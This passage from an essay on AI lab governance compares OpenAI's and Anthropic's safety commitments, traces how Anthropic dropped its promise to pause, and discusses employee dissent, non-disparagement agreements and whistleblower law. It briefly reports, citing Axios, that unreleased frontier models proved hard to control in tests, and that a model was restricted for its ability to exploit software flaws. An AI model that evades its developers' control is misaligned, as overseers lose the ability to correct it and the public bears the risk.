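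OpenAI's present rules on safety are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. When OpenAI's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns, a condition Delaware's attorney general set for accepting the company's restructuring. Anthropic's directors have to balance the mission with shareholders' returns. A safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation can also block a release.

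The attorneys general supervise the Foundation because it is a charity, so someone other than a shareholder can enforce OpenAI's obligations. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in overruling that board they would mostly have been overruling themselves.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were, and each higher level required stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic promised that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up.

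| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | It keeps the promise but gets more freedom to decide which safeguards are good enough |
| May 2025 | It stops requiring protection against some employees stealing a model, about a week before it releases the first model that needed this level of security |
| February 2026 | It drops the promise to pause on its own, and promises regular public reports on risk |

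Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition limits how long a delay could last. If Anthropic led by three months and stopped, its rivals would catch up in about three months, and the policy would no longer call for a delay.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that month that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

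The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had rivals. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. The argument about testing is better, because the company has since learned how hard it is to prove a model safe. An honest weak promise is also better than a strong one the company no longer intends to keep.

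In the same month, Anthropic kept a different promise by refusing to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using the company's products. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money and political favour for a principle. It was also much easier to check than a promise to pause, because everyone could see whether Anthropic signed the contract.

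Dario Amodei made a broader promise on the day Anthropic went public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems, which sounds close to the original promise. But thezvi reads the prospectus, published less than a month earlier, to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If Amodei meant what he said, he could put the promise to pause back in the policy.

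California law now gives such policies some legal force. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes, though a public finding against the company would harm it more by damaging its reputation. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a company can avoid a violation by dropping a promise before acting against it.

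### Leaving, complaining and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, so they may complain more. If leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

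Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are seriously worried about safety. If the ten most worried resign and the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried, the share of worried researchers falls from 30% to 20%. The lab becomes less cautious even though no one has changed their mind, and fewer researchers will support the next objection.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put more emphasis on safety. Their departure removed seven critics from OpenAI and created a new competitor. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. Moves like these can punish a careless lab by giving its talent to a rival, but they don't slow the industry.

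Employees who complain have more influence if they might leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive within days by threatening to resign. The lab employees who signed July's statement on pacing AI made no such threat, and their employers could agree with them without changing anything.

### The agreements that put vested shares at risk

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could also lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox.

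Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and in the end kept his shares, though he had expected refusing to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then reported that company documents with Altman's signature gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within about a week of her first article, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not take their shares and had released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

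OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it didn't need to if people signed. Anyone who judged the company by what its former employees said in those years was missing the views of those who had been paid to keep quiet.

Anthropic has faced a similar accusation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's claim that Anthropic's severance agreements contained hidden clauses against criticizing the company, and that the company changed course only after the outcry over OpenAI. A severance agreement usually offers a departing employee extra money in return for a promise. That is less coercive than threatening to take away shares they have already earned, but the public still hears less criticism.

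In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn people about AI's dangers. They wanted companies to drop agreements against criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, presumably because they feared for their jobs, even though the company had backed down over the shares less than two weeks earlier.

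### What changed after Jacob Coxon resigned

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that some people building AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown as a response to Coxon.

One researcher's resignation may therefore have achieved more than a statement with over a thousand signatures. But the statement came first and had shown Amodei that many of his staff were worried. He may have been planning the essay anyway.

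The clearest result was the promise to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems. These evaluators could tell the public things the company might prefer to keep quiet, but they couldn't stop a training run. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has since found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because AI helps with the work.

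Amodei told CNBC in November that AI had let a company used to driving at 60 miles an hour go 200, and that Anthropic might choose to go 90. METR's estimate would put the speed nearer 120. The comparison is loose because Amodei's numbers were illustrative, but even 90 would be faster than the original 60.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and outsiders can't check anonymous claims about secret models. But these employees have seen the models, and their worries fit the public statement in July.

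Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would stop criminals from using them, but a lab could still use a dangerous model to build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that a model isn't safe just because it is internal, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies were describing what might happen, and they did so under pressure from reporters.

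Anthropic's handling of Mythos is firmer evidence that a lab will delay a release. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, after tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public, so most customers waited about two months for a model of this class. The original Mythos was still restricted in November. Anthropic's leaders made this choice themselves, before Coxon resigned. There seems to be no public case of a frontier lab stopping a training run because its staff objected.

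### Do shares keep staff quiet?

Tallarita thinks large shareholdings could affect how Anthropic's staff approach safety decisions, through the share price or through fear of dismissal. For most employees, the effect of fear of dismissal is much larger.

Suppose an engineer has $40 million of shares, including $9 million that haven't vested. If she criticises her lab in public and the share price falls by 0.1%, she loses $40,000. If the criticism gives her a 10% chance of losing her job and her unvested shares, her expected loss is $900,000. She could avoid most of that risk by signing a letter with a thousand colleagues, because a lab can't easily dismiss them all. This may be why so many people signed July's statement and so few have done what Coxon did.

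Once all of an employee's shares have vested, she would lose only her future pay if she were dismissed. If unvested shares keep staff quiet, public criticism should come disproportionately from people whose shares have mostly vested. Researchers could test this by comparing named critics' start dates with those of their colleagues. A good time to do so would be spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will first be able to sell or give away most of their shares, according to KSL.

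Some employees say nothing in public because they agree with the company or think they can do more by arguing inside it. Staff who hold Class E shares can also vote to help the founders abolish the Trust, but they don't seem to have a similar vote that would let them side with the trustees against the founders.

### What the law protects

California's 2025 law also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, and the company may not punish them for it. The law counts a danger as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer outside the safety team who notices the same danger has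 to rely on older, more general laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a manager. Anthropic has told investors a great deal about its approach to safety, so an employee who found it had misrepresented a safety test might be able to report this as fraud. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so its staff may have to go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, to get comparable federal protection.

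The commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A $100 million penalty could earn an employee $10 million to $30 million, about as much as a typical 2026 recruit at Anthropic holds in shares. But the payment is much less certain than the shares, and such cases often take years.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers nationwide, but Congress hadn't passed it by the time California's law took effect. Even such a law might not have helped Coxon, because his main complaint was that the labs were moving too fast, which is legal. An employee has a good chance of protection when reporting a falsified test to a regulator, but may have very little when telling a newspaper that an honest test result was frightening.
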